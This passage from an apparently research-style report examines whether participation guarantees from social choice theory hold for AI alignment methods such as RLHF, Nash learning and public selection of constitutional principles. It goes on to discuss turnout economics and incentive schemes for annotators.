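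Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite participation as an advantage of maximal lotteries but do not specify a grade. Maximal lotteries satisfy only the weakest grade, SD-participation, and so does Nash learning when it has full rankings and an exact solution.

Even that guarantee fails when people compare only some of the responses. Suppose six people's preferences form a cycle in which the full answer beats caveats, caveats beat a refusal and a refusal beats the full answer, each by 4 to 2. The maximal lottery gives each response a one-third chance. The sedative user ranks the full answer first, caveats second and a refusal last, but the developer asks her to compare only the first two. She picks the full answer, which widens its lead over caveats to 5 to 2. This raises the chance of a refusal, her last choice, to 39 per cent and lowers the chance of each of the others to 30 per cent.

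As in RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, and this weakens the participation proof. Let p be the lottery if person i joins, p′ the lottery if she doesn't, K the distance from the original model and τ the strength of the penalty. The four-line argument for maximal lotteries then gives only

φᵢ(p, p′) ≥ 2τ(K(p) − K(p′)),

where φᵢ is again her advantage under pairwise comparison. If joining moves the model back towards its original behaviour, the right side is negative and she may lose a little. A developer can remove this gap by reducing τ in proportion to 1/n as the number of participants n grows, because the penalty terms then cancel.

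Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, which had to name a favourite colour. For each dataset, they simulated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one member of an imaginary population. They trained one copy by RLHF and another by a form of Nash learning, neither with a penalty for drifting.

| Imaginary population | RLHF | Nash learning |
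|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same people, without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Always green | About a third each |

The results match the theory. In the first population, red has a higher Borda score than blue, although three of the five people rank blue first. Removing green puts blue ahead of red. In the cycle, all three colours have equal Borda scores, so the choice of green was an accident of training.

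This is good evidence that the two training methods can behave like their voting rules when there are only three possible answers, but it provides little evidence about long responses. The comparison was also uneven, because Nash learning used the preference percentages directly, while RLHF had to learn a reward model from the data. Nobody joined or left the imaginary populations, so participation remains untested. Testing it would involve retraining the model without one person's comparisons and checking whether that person preferred the result.

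Nash learning also has an advantage in welfare. Halpern and colleagues report results by Paul Gölz and others on distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best possible average utility and the average a method achieves. The results assume that annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a precision η that measures how reliably they pick what they prefer. For large η, the distortion of Nash learning is at most about η/2, and no method that uses one anonymous comparison per annotator can do better. The distortion of standard RLHF is at least about η and may grow as fast as η². A developer might reasonably accept a weaker participation guarantee in exchange for lower distortion.

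The probabilities in a maximal lottery can also change abruptly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these lotteries to compare chatbots and gives an example with two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which model 3 beats model 1. With the margins in the example, model 1 gets all the probability if English speakers are just over half the users. If they are just under half, models 1 and 3 get about half each. One new user could therefore make a large difference near that point and almost none elsewhere.

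Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over a range of plausible population mixes. They prove several properties of these lotteries, but not participation.

### Proportional and welfare-based alignment

Both RLHF and Nash learning can produce a model that follows only the majority's preference, even when the majority is narrow. If 51 per cent of people prefer a full answer to a refusal and the model maximises its objective without a penalty, it will always give the full answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* instead proposes population-proportional alignment, which requires each response to have a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is between 0 and 1 and can depend on everyone's rankings.

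Random dictatorship achieves this with α = 1, but nobody can compute it from anonymous comparisons alone. Suppose half the participants in one population rank the full answer first, caveats second and a refusal last, while half in another rank caveats first, the full answer second and a refusal last. In each population, the other half have the reverse ranking. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but random dictatorship would never choose caveats in the first, where they are nobody's favourite, and would choose them half the time in the second, where they are the favourite of half the people.

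The proposed method works out which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons and then picks a lottery close to them. The accompanying proofs establish Pareto efficiency and a limit on how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting. They don't cover participation, which doesn't follow from proportionality because a newcomer can raise her favourite's share while α falls, so the minimum for that response may fall too. A developer who wants this kind of proportionality with a proven participation guarantee could ask participants for their favourite response and run random dictatorship.

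Wojtowicz and colleagues propose optimising people's welfare directly. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, which lets them summarise all of a model's choices in one list of numbers, called its impact. Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of those numbers. The achievable impacts form a convex set, so finding the one with the highest total welfare is a standard optimisation problem. The developer can also add limits, such as a minimum level of welfare for each person.

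Without floors, the argument for maximal lotteries also works with expected utility in place of pairwise comparison, so no one lowers their own expected utility by joining. This remains true with fixed floors. If the outcome without the newcomer would put her below her floor, joining raises her to at least that floor. Otherwise, that outcome is still available once she joins, and the original argument applies. The proof assumes that everyone else's floor stays the same and that some outcome satisfies all the floors. It doesn't cover floors that change when someone joins, such as the welfare each person would get under random dictatorship.

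Another of their limits caps the harm that accommodating one person does to everyone else, so people have less influence if accommodating them would greatly harm others. It is unproved whether such a person might then do better by staying away.

The welfare approach requires information about how strongly people care, but rankings don't reveal this and participants may exaggerate it. Random dictatorship requires much less information, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce its average effects or come arbitrarily close. But random dictatorship's share of the best possible welfare can fall towards zero when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in their four datasets.

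One of these datasets contains the preferences of 2,387 annotators over chatbot responses. Under RLHF, random dictatorship and unconstrained welfare maximisation, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen at random between the two options. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people had floors that were hard to satisfy, and including them left everyone else worse off. A process can therefore give these people a reason to join while giving the other participants a reason not to invite them.

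### Should a model answer by lottery?

The strongest participation guarantees need lotteries, and over many conversations a lottery's probabilities become the frequencies of each outcome. If the chance of a refusal rises from 20 to 20.1 per cent, about ten more of every 10,000 users who ask about the sedative will get a refusal. No single user would notice this, but it is a real change to a pharmacist who sees the consequences across a whole town.

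The argument for randomising is stronger for some tasks than for others. Halpern and colleagues suggest that sampling from models with different preferences could keep responses varied, which is particularly useful in creative work, such as when someone asks for ten story ideas. Variety across users makes little difference to someone who asks once how to stop taking a sedative, because she gets only one answer.

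When a model refuses inconsistently, two users in the same position get different treatment for no reason that either could accept, and neither can learn what to expect. The refusals may also fail to keep the schedule from users. If the model refuses 80 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the schedule, and each attempt is independent, a user who asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting it. Persistent users are then the most likely to get the schedule, and the participants who wanted a refusal get much less than the lottery appeared to give them.

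A developer can avoid much of this by drawing once for each behaviour rule instead of once for each conversation. Under random dictatorship, the chosen participant's favourite response would then apply to every user until the next consultation. Participants have the same chances as before, so their reason to join is unchanged, and users can't get a different response by asking again. But one side may get nothing for a year. A separate draw for each user would spread the outcomes more evenly, but users in the same position would again get different answers, and a determined user could open a second account to get another draw.

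For some questions, the developer can include several views in one response, or let each user choose among models with different preferences. Halpern and colleagues list both options. Neither settles the sedative case, because a response can't both provide the schedule and withhold it. Letting the user choose also gives no say to the relatives and pharmacists who would have to deal with the consequences.

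## What changes when participants choose a list of principles?

When a developer asks the public for principles, the result is usually a list. Participants see short statements, such as "Explain refusals" or "Warn of serious risks", and the developer keeps those with enough support. When someone joins, one principle she favours may enter the list and another may drop out, so we need a way to compare lists before we can say whether joining helped her.

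In *Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Bullinger, Dong and colleagues (2024) use approval ballots, on which each participant marks the principles she approves. A voting rule then picks a fixed number of principles. They assume each participant prefers whichever list contains more of the principles she approves. A rule satisfies participation if nobody can get more of the principles they approve onto the list by not voting.

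### Rules that score whole lists

Much like the Borda rule, a scoring rule for lists uses each ballot to give points to every possible list, and the list with the most points wins. The points depend on how many approved principles the list contains. Under multiwinner approval voting, a ballot gives a list one point for each approved principle, so the most widely approved principles win. Proportional approval voting (PAV) gives 1 point for the first approved principle on the list, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. These declining points make it harder for a majority to fill every place on the list.

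Bullinger and colleagues prove that all such rules satisfy participation, even for groups that abstain together. Suppose that list W would win without the group, and that every member approves at least as many principles in W as in the list that wins when they vote. Their ballots then give W at least as many points as they give that list, so removing the ballots can't help W catch up.

The guarantee covers only the number of approved principles on the list, so a participant can still lose the one she cares about most by taking part. Suppose 20 people use PAV to choose two principles from P, Q, R and S. Four approve P and Q, four approve P and R, six approve only S, three only Q and three only R. The lists {P, S} and {Q, R} tie for first place with 14 points each, and the tie-break favours {P, S}. A newcomer who approves P, Q and R, and cares most about P, then adds one point to {P, S} and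 one and a half to {Q, R}, so {Q, R} wins. The list now contains two principles she approves instead of one, but it no longer includes P.

### Rules that pick one principle at a time

Scoring every list can take a long time, since 100 statements yield about 75 million possible lists of five. Many rules therefore build the list one principle at a time. Sequential PAV, for example, always adds the principle that raises the PAV score most.

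These rules choose each principle without accounting for later choices, so an early pick affects all the later ones. Bullinger and colleagues illustrate this with four ballots, which approve {a, b}, {b, c}, {a} and {c}. If c is already on the list, nearly all common sequential rules add a next rather than b, because one of b's two supporters already has c. A participant whose ballot gets one approved principle chosen first can therefore cause the rule to skip the others they approve.

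They prove that a sequential rule fails participation for lists of three or more if it starts with the most approved principle, lets a large enough group of voters outweigh the rest, and favours principles whose supporters have got less so far. This covers every sequential version of rules like PAV except plain approval voting, as well as two proportional methods, sequential Phragmén and the method of equal shares. With a list of ten, someone might get nine principles they approve of by abstaining and only one by voting.

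The longer version of *Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2023) contains a small example for the method of equal shares. With principles as the candidates, 51 people choose five:

| People | Principles they approve |
|---|---|
| 20 | Admit uncertainty, Cite sources, Don't flatter |
| 10 | Warn of serious risks, Refer to professionals |
| 10 | Warn of serious risks, Refer to professionals, Explain refusals |
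| 9 | Explain refusals, Give full medical information |
| 2 | Give full medical information |

The method divides an imaginary budget, here 500 credits, equally among participants. Each principle costs 100 credits, which its supporters split as equally as their remaining credits allow. The method always buys the principle for which the highest individual payment is lowest.

Suppose one of the two people in the bottom row stays at home. The other 50 have 10 credits each.

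1. The 20 people in the top row buy two of their three principles, at 5 credits each per principle.
2. The 20 people in the next two rows buy both "Warn of serious risks" and "Refer to professionals", also at 5 credits each.
3. Only ten people have any credits left. All of them approve "Give full medical information", and they buy it for 10 credits each.

If she votes, the same 500 credits are split among 51 people, who get about 9.80 each.

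1. The top row buys one principle and has 96 credits left, 4 too few for another. The same happens to the 20 people in the next two rows.
2. The 11 supporters of "Give full medical information" can afford it at 9.09 credits each, but the method buys "Explain refusals" first because its highest individual payment is lower. Ten of its supporters put in their last 4.80 credits, and the other nine pay 5.77 each.
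3. Those nine now have about 4 credits each. Together with the two people in the bottom row, they have 56 credits, too few for "Give full medical information".
4. To fill the last two places, the method gives everyone extra credits at the same rate until some principle's supporters have 100. The top row needs 0.2 more each for its second principle, and the next two rows need 2.6 each for theirs. The supporters of "Give full medical information" would need 4 each, so they miss out.

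Her vote therefore replaces the only principle she approves with "Explain refusals", which she doesn't approve. PAV would choose the second of these lists whether or not she voted, so she would lose nothing by voting, though she wouldn't get the principle she wants.

### Partial remedies

Bullinger and colleagues find some conditions under which a participant cannot gain by abstaining when a sequential rule is used. Under sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén, someone who approves nothing on the winning list could not have gained by abstaining. Her ballot supported only losing principles, which would have had even less support without it. The method of equal shares does not provide even this minimal guarantee, as the example with 51 people shows.

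All three rules also satisfy participation if, for any two principles, either everyone who supports one also supports the other or nobody supports both. This condition would hold if people split into parties with separate platforms. It is unlikely to hold for dozens of statements about a chatbot's behaviour, because people who agree on privacy may well disagree on medical advice.

The last remedy is that participants may be unable to tell when abstaining would help. Bullinger and colleagues prove that working this out under these sequential rules is NP-hard, even for someone who knows every ballot, so no known method is fast in all cases. But the difficulty comes from ties, because their model considers every list that some way of breaking ties could produce. If the developer publishes a fixed tie-breaking order along with the ballots, participants can run the count with and without their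 own ballot and compare the results.

### When principles receive weights

A fixed list of principles, like a single winning response, can't reward every participant, but weights on the principles can. For example, when a feedback model compares two responses, the developer could randomly choose which principle it applies, using probabilities set by the participants.

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study this kind of problem for options such as public projects or club meeting times. Each person approves some options, and her utility is the total share that those options receive. Three of the rules they discuss are:

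- The utilitarian rule gives everything to the most approved option and splits the total equally if there is a tie.
- The conditional utilitarian rule gives each of n people control of a 1/n share. Each share goes to whichever of that person's approved options has the most supporters overall, again with equal splits for ties.
- The Nash product rule chooses the shares that maximise the product of everyone's utilities.

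Suppose two people approve only "Warn of serious risks". A third approves that and "Refer to professionals", a fourth approves "Refer to professionals" and "Give full medical information", and the sedative user approves only "Give full medical information". The rules produce these weights:

| Rule | Warn of serious risks | Refer to professionals | Give full medical information |
|---|---|---|---|
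| Utilitarian | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Conditional utilitarian | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Nash product | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Warnings have three supporters and the other principles have two each, so the utilitarian rule gives warnings 100 per cent. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the first three people put their 20 per cent shares on warnings. The fourth splits her share between two equally popular principles, and the user puts hers on full information.

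In the Nash product rule, w, r and f are the three weights, in the order of the columns, and the product is w²(w + r)(r + f)f. If r is zero, this becomes w³f², which is largest when w is 60 per cent and f is 40 per cent. Moving any weight from either of these to referrals would reduce the product.

If the user did not join, all three rules would give full information no weight, because the fourth person's other principle would have more support. Joining therefore gains the user nothing under the utilitarian rule, 30 percentage points under the conditional utilitarian rule and 40 under the Nash product rule.

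Aziz and colleagues prove that the last two rules make joining strictly worthwhile unless the person's approved options already had all the weight. On approval ballots, this is the same as very strong SD-participation, the strongest of the three grades defined by stochastic dominance. The core of the argument for the Nash product rule is that the shares chosen without a newcomer maximise the product of the other people's utilities. If those shares also gave her more than the shares chosen with her, they would have the larger product for the whole group, and the rule would have chosen them.

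The utilitarian and Nash product rules are always efficient. On approval ballots, the Nash product rule therefore combines efficiency with the strongest participation guarantee. It is still unknown whether any rule can do this for rankings with ties.

The conditional utilitarian rule is efficient with up to three options, as here, but not always with more. In an example based on one from Aziz and colleagues, five people approve {c, d}, {d}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, d}. The rule gives 20 per cent to a, 10 per cent each to b and c, and 60 per cent to d. Moving b's share to a and c's share to d would raise the second person's utility from 60 to 70 per cent and leave everyone else's unchanged. Aziz and colleagues' bound on such losses implies that, with 1,000 participants, no other division could give everyone more than about 3.7 times the utility they get under this rule.

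The conditional utilitarian rule has the advantage of being strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. Under the Nash product rule, the third person in the table can gain by hiding her approval of warnings. If she does, the weights become 40 per cent for warnings and 30 per cent for each of the others, which raises the total for the two principles she really approves from 60 to 70 per cent. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, that total is 70 per cent whether or not she tells this lie. Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong proved in 2005 that no rule is efficient and strategyproof while also guaranteeing each of n people at least a 1/n share for options they approve, so a developer has to give up at least one of these properties.

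The Nash product rule can also distribute resources that participants contribute themselves. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) applies it to voluntary donations and proves that it is efficient, gives donors a strong incentive to take part, and spends each donation only on projects its donor finds acceptable.

### Agreement across opinion groups

Some processes look for statements that people with different opinions all support. On Polis, an online platform used in several public consultations about AI, people vote on short statements, and software groups those who vote alike. Collective Constitutional AI, a method for drafting a constitution from public input, has used Polis. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the method has no formal guarantees and doesn't draw on established results from social choice theory.

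One simple way to measure agreement across groups is to find the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiply those shares. The following analysis of this rule is original to this report.

If the groups are fixed, a newcomer's votes can make a statement she supports lose its place only to another that she supports. This is because her agreement with a statement raises the proportion of her group that supports it, or leaves it at 100 per cent, and her disagreement can't raise it.

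If the software redraws the groups after each vote, she can lose a statement outright. Suppose 13 people vote on six statements:

| People | "Explain refusals" | Two statements on medicine | Three statements on politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| 6 | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| 3 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |

The software counts agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0. It splits people into the two groups that minimise the total squared distance between each person's votes and their group's average. That total is 7.2 if the four join the six, 8.0 if the three join the six, and 8.6 if the four join the three, so the groups have ten and three members. Forty per cent of the larger group and everyone in the smaller one support "Explain refusals", so its score is 0.40.

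A newcomer then votes exactly like the four. Grouping these five with the six would give a total of 8.2, so the software groups the three with the six instead, for a lower total of 8.0. All five members of one group support "Explain refusals", but only three of the nine in the other do, and the statement's score falls to 0.33. If the developer keeps statements that score at least 0.35, her vote removes the only one of her statements that would have made the list. The other five score zero with or without her vote, because one group unanimously rejects each of them.

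This example shows that the paradox can occur, but not how often. It is much smaller than a real consultation and always uses two groups, whereas a platform may also choose the number of groups from the data. A developer could prevent the problem by fixing the groups before counting the votes used to select statements.

### From principles to responses

All these guarantees concern the list or the weights, but participants also care about how the model responds. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that approval ballots cannot express complementarities, where the value of one option depends on another. This is a serious limitation when the options are principles. The sedative user might approve both "Give full medical information" and "Put the user's safety first". If her vote adds only the safety principle to the list, the list contains one more principle she approves, so the rule's guarantee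 holds. But if that principle leads the model to refuse, she gets a worse response than if she had not voted.

Training can also change the weight a principle carries. Suppose the developer applies "Warn of serious risks", which always favours the answer with caveats, in 60 per cent of comparisons, and "Give full medical information", which always favours the full answer, in the other 40 per cent. The reward model then receives the same 60–40 split as in the earlier example with 100 annotators, where strong optimisation cut the full answer to less than 2 per cent. The user still gains by joining, but far less than a weight of 40 per cent suggests.

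Bachmann and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand perfect guarantees from machine-learning systems, and propose measuring how often participation fails. A developer would take many prompts and sets of stated preferences, remove one person's preferences at a time, and count how often the response that includes them is at least as good for that person as the one that doesn't. For a list of principles, the developer would redo the selection without one person's ballot and compare models that follow the two lists. This test would reveal conflicts and misreadings that the ballots can't show, but the developer would still need to know which responses that person prefers.

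## Is the gain large enough to be worth the effort?

Even if joining can only help her, the sedative user may decide that the help is too small to be worth an evening's reading. Anthony Downs raised this problem about elections in 1957. One ballot almost never changes the result of a large election, so its expected benefit is tiny and seems too small to justify even a short trip to the polling station. Yet millions of people vote, which political scientists call the paradox of voting.

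William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put the decision into a formula in 1968. A person votes if

pB + D > C.

Here p is the probability that her ballot changes the result, and B is how much better the new result would be for her. C is the cost of voting, including the time she spends deciding what she thinks. D is whatever she gets from voting regardless of the result, such as the satisfaction of doing her duty. If the process sets a lottery over results, the difference in her expected utility between joining and abstaining replaces pB.

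D is weak because it can explain any turnout after the event. A retrospective on the article, *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), says that adding D raised the question of whether voting had become rational only because rationality had become a tautology. D is more useful if a researcher can change it and see whether more people vote.

### The gain for one person among 1,001

Suppose 1,000 other people take part and there are two options, a full answer worth 1 to the sedative user and a refusal worth 0. Under majority vote with a coin toss for ties, her ballot matters only if the others split 500–500. In that case, voting raises her chance of getting a full answer from one half to 1, so her gain is half the probability of that split. Under random dictatorship, her gain is the share of the others who favour a refusal, divided by 1,001. Under either rule, her average gain depends on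 how she expects the others to choose.

| What she expects of the others | Majority vote | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Each is equally likely to favour either option | 0.0126 | 0.0005 |
| Each favours the full answer with probability 0.55 | 0.00008 | 0.00045 |
| Each favours a refusal with probability 0.55 | 0.00008 | 0.00055 |
| Every split is equally likely | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

These figures are calculated and don't measure how anyone behaves. In the first row, majority vote gives her about 25 times as much reason to join as random dictatorship does. A slight lean in opinion reverses this, because it makes an exact tie very unlikely. In the last row, the two gains are exactly equal, at 1 in 2,002.

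Her forecast will usually fall between these cases. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, consider a voter who expects each side to get between 47 and 53 per cent. They put her chance of being decisive among n voters at about 1/(0.12n), or roughly 0.008 for 1,000 voters. Majority vote therefore gives her a larger incentive than random dictatorship if she expects a close result, but a smaller one if she is confident that the result will be lopsided.

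Random dictatorship satisfies very strong SD-participation, unlike majority vote, but this guarantees only that a participant has an incentive, not that the incentive is large. If she would pay $100 to get the full answer instead of a refusal, a 0.0005 increase in the probability of getting it is worth five cents to her. With the mixture of 1 per cent random dictatorship and 99 per cent Borda, the certain part of her gain is worth a twentieth of a cent.

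### When most people stay away

If the gain is this small, many people will not take part, and those who do may want something different from those who don't. *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* (Meir, 2025) gives typical turnouts of 52 to 62 per cent for US presidential elections, 30 to 80 per cent for Swiss referendums and 1 to 14 per cent for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public spending. In the paper's main example, 60 per cent of a population prefer A to B, but A's supporters know less about the question or find it harder to vote. B can then win, even though no supporter of A would have lost anything by voting.

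Meir argues that theorists should study abstention at least as closely as strategic voting, because a change of a few percentage points in turnout probably affects results more than occasional misreporting does. He points out that most game-theoretic models predict tiny turnout in a large population even under voting rules that satisfy participation, so proving that a rule satisfies participation is at most a partial solution.

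The evidence on how often low turnout changes results is mixed. Meir cites an estimate that more than 3 per cent of company board decisions would have gone the other way if the whole board had voted. He also cites research finding that higher turnout in Swiss referendums would probably not have changed the outcomes but would have made them more legitimate.

A lottery can be efficient and still ignore what most of the affected people want, so checking for efficiency doesn't reveal the problem. If participants have strict rankings and their lottery is SD-efficient, it stays SD-efficient when we add the people who stayed away, because any change that benefited everyone would also benefit the participants, and SD-efficiency rules that out.

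### Caring about other people

The calculation changes if the sedative user cares what happens to other users. Edlin and colleagues add a term for the benefit to others, which grows with the number of people affected. The chance of being decisive falls as more people vote, but more people benefit if the vote succeeds, so the two effects roughly cancel. In their example, a third of a population votes, the result is expected to be close, and a voter believes that her candidate would be worth $10 to each citizen. Her vote then gives the others an expected $250 in total. If she values a benefit to someone else at a tenth of a benefit to herself, voting is worthwhile if it costs her less than $25.

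A consultation about a chatbot can affect far more people per participant. Suppose a million people ask about sedatives in a year and our user thinks the full answer would be worth $1 to each of them. If 1,000 others take part and the outcome is decided by random dictatorship, her ballot is worth an expected $500 in total to the people asking, or $50 after the same discount, which could well justify spending an evening on it.

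But this depends on her believing that her favourite response is better for people in general. Edlin and colleagues treat the two sides of an election as disagreeing about what is best for everyone, whereas in the sedative case some of the conflict is between people's interests. If she accepts that the full answer would help people who live far from a clinic and endanger as many others, the net benefit may be close to zero, which would leave her little altruistic reason to vote. Altruism may also change how she votes. Edlin and colleagues predict that people who vote for altruistic reasons will support what they think is good for others, so a developer who wants to know what each participant needs for herself would have to ask for that.

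### Asking fewer people

A developer can make each ballot count for more by asking fewer people. On a panel of 25, if each of the other 24 members is equally likely to favour either response, the user's ballot is worth 0.08 under majority vote and 0.02 under random dictatorship. Choosing members at random can keep the panel roughly representative, but a small panel can still choose the less popular response. Meir calculates that if 60 per cent of a population prefer A, a majority vote among three randomly chosen people picks B about 35 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 15 per cent for 25 people and 2 per cent for 101.

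Drawing the panel by lot does not increase anyone's influence before the draw. If 25 of 1,001 people get a seat, the user's expected gain under random dictatorship is still 0.0005. But she learns whether she has a seat before she spends any time on the question, and the 976 people without a seat spend none.

Under random dictatorship, the developer could even draw the decisive person first and ask only her. If the person drawn always accepts, the chances of each response are the same as if all 1,001 had voted. One drawback of sampling is that everyone else has no reason to think about the issues. Meir illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which a computer picks a single voter to represent the whole United States. The loss seems smaller for a rule about sedatives than for a national election, since few users would have studied the question anyway.

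A bigger difficulty is that people can decline to take part. Suppose 60 per cent of the population want the full answer and 3 per cent of them accept an invitation, while 6 per cent of those who want a refusal accept. Then only 43 per cent of those who accept want the full answer, although most of the population does. The developer can select from those who accept to match the population by age or region, but this corrects the imbalance only to the extent that opinions about sedatives vary with age and region. Real influence and payment should both make people more willing to accept.

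### Paying people to take part

Payment offsets the cost side of the inequality. A gain of 0.0005 would match a $25 payment only if the outcome were worth $50,000 to the participant.

*Incentivizing Participation Would Increase Voter Turnout and Political Information* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) describes a field experiment in which a researcher surveyed 349 people before and after San Francisco's 2011 municipal election. Half of them, chosen at random, received a prepaid $25 card that worked only if they voted. The article concludes that such incentives would raise turnout and political knowledge. In *A cash lottery increases voter turnout*, La Raja and Schaffner (2022) offered undergraduates at a large public university lottery prizes tied to a student government election. The prizes appeared to raise turnout significantly, especially among students of lower socio-economic status.

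That last result matters for a developer because payment may change who takes part as well as how many. Meir cites evidence that some age, racial and socio-economic groups vote in participatory budgeting much more than others. Payment would reduce this imbalance if it drew in the groups that vote less. But both experiments concerned elections, and the student election started from a low turnout, so neither shows how large the effect would be in a consultation about a chatbot.

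Small payments can also put volunteers off. *In Absence of Money*, a study of volunteer work, describes an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which volunteers given small cash rewards worked fewer hours than those given nothing. Someone who would comment on a model's behaviour out of public spirit might find an offer of two dollars slightly insulting. A developer who pays participants should probably pay enough to cover their time.

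### Duty and visible effect

Researchers have tried to explain D. Gerber, Green and Larimer (*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, 2008) separate the satisfaction of following a norm from outside pressure to follow it. DellaVigna, List and colleagues (*Voting to Tell Others*, 2014) argue that people vote partly because others will ask whether they did. They ran a door-to-door survey about turnout and varied the advance notice, length, payment and reward for lying.

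Results from an experiment of this kind, summarised by the research network J-PAL, suggest that shame at not voting matters more than pride in voting. When a flyer warned that the survey would ask about voting, the share of non-voting households that completed it fell by six percentage points, or 20 per cent. The warning made no difference among households that had voted. A turnout campaign in the same research raised turnout by 1.3 percentage points from 60 per cent in 2010, but had no effect in 2012. Cutting the payment for the survey from ten dollars to nothing also reduced survey participation significantly.

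These effects come from a setting where most people think they ought to vote. Nobody is likely to ask the sedative user whether she answered a consultation about chatbots, so a developer can't rely much on duty or shame to get people to take part.

Showing participants what their ballots do might help more, but the evidence is thin. Mitchell surveyed Californian voters and non-voters in 2018 and concluded that feeling powerless and feeling poorly informed may both contribute to low turnout. Meir suggests holding a second round only if the first is nearly tied, so that people realise their votes could be decisive. Random dictatorship has no near ties to announce, but the developer can tell each participant how much difference she made. With a separate draw for each conversation, our user's ballot would change the response for about five in every 10,000 people who asked, which she may find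 impressive or discouraging.

### When an uninformed person should abstain

Higher turnout is not always better. In 1996 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that an uninformed person may be right to abstain even if voting takes no effort. Suppose a pharmacist and a neighbour are the only voters, and both want a chatbot to give the safer of two dosing schedules. The pharmacist knows which is safer, but the neighbour would be guessing. The neighbour's vote changes nothing if it matches the pharmacist's. Otherwise it creates a tie, and a coin toss may select the less safe schedule. Her vote can therefore only do harm, even if her guesses are somewhat better than chance.

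A participation guarantee doesn't protect a voter whose ranking rests on a medical mistake, because it uses the ranking on her ballot to judge whether her lottery has improved.

Random dictatorship is especially vulnerable to this, because every ballot affects the result. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the two schedules, 100 know which one is safe and 900 guess at random. A majority vote picks the safe schedule more than 99.9 per cent of the time, since the guesses mostly cancel out. Random dictatorship picks it only 55 per cent of the time. If the 900 abstained, both rules would always pick the safe schedule.

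The argument holds only if everyone wants the same thing. A pharmacist and a patient may disagree about whether a chatbot should give the patient the schedule at all, so the pharmacist's vote can't replace the patient's. A developer could ask experts which schedule is safe and ask everyone else how much the model should disclose. This might also bring in some of the people in Mitchell's survey who felt poorly informed, since they may know enough to answer the question about disclosure.

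*If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* (2016), the paper on the San Francisco experiment, argues that how much people know depends partly on whether they have a reason to vote, so there is no need to choose between high turnout and informed voters.

Unsure voters could also delegate their votes to better-informed people. Meir reports that this can improve results in theory, but that in experiments too many people delegated and the results were poor. He proposes giving each delegate a weight equal to the square root of their number of followers. A delegate with 25 followers would then have a weight of 5, while two delegates with 12 each would have a combined weight of about 6.9. Voters would therefore have more influence if they took the trouble to find a less popular delegate.

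### Turning up and paying attention

Paid annotators take part, but they can click at random. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model this with η, the share of comparisons that an annotator judges carefully, and treat the rest as coin tosses. If everyone is careful half the time and careful judgments favour the answer with caveats by 60 to 40, the recorded split is 55 to 45.

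The company wants a high η but cannot observe it. In the model, the annotator chooses η to maximise

G(w) − E(η),

where w is her pay, G(w) is what the money is worth to her and E(η) is the effort of being careful. The contract must also leave her at least as well off as refusing the job. The chatbot's eventual behaviour does not appear in her calculation, so B is zero and the fee alone has to cover the cost.

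An annotator's work is hard to check because people legitimately disagree about which response is better. A company could ask an expert to repeat some of her comparisons, but she may honestly disagree with the expert. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 comparisons to separate careful from careless annotators with reasonable accuracy. If she makes 1,000 comparisons a week, that is a tenth to half of her week's work, and the company might as well hire the expert to do the job.

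They propose showing her some pairs twice. The probability that her two answers agree is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator agrees with herself 95 per cent of the time, one who is careful on 80 per cent of pairs does so 86 per cent of the time, and one who guesses throughout does so half the time.

The company can then pay a bonus to anyone whose agreement rate passes a threshold, or let pay rise steadily with the rate. The bonus is simpler, but a self-interested annotator will do only enough work to expect to pass by a small margin. Liu and colleagues compare each contract with an ideal one in which the company could see η. The company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with steadily rising pay, where n is the number of repeated pairs. Increasing n from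 100 to 400 would cut the loss to about 44 per cent of its original size with the bonus and to 25 per cent with rising pay.

Alternatively, the company can hide test pairs with known answers, often called golden questions, in the ordinary work and pay a bonus to annotators who get them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these pairs should have clear answers and look like all the others. They select the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's prediction matched the human choice for more than 90 per cent of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

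A study of 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, used both disguised test questions and ones with an obvious instruction, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed the disguised questions were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who failed, and this gap was larger than the one for the obvious questions. This is evidence that disguised questions identify careful people better, but it doesn't establish that a bonus makes careless people careful.

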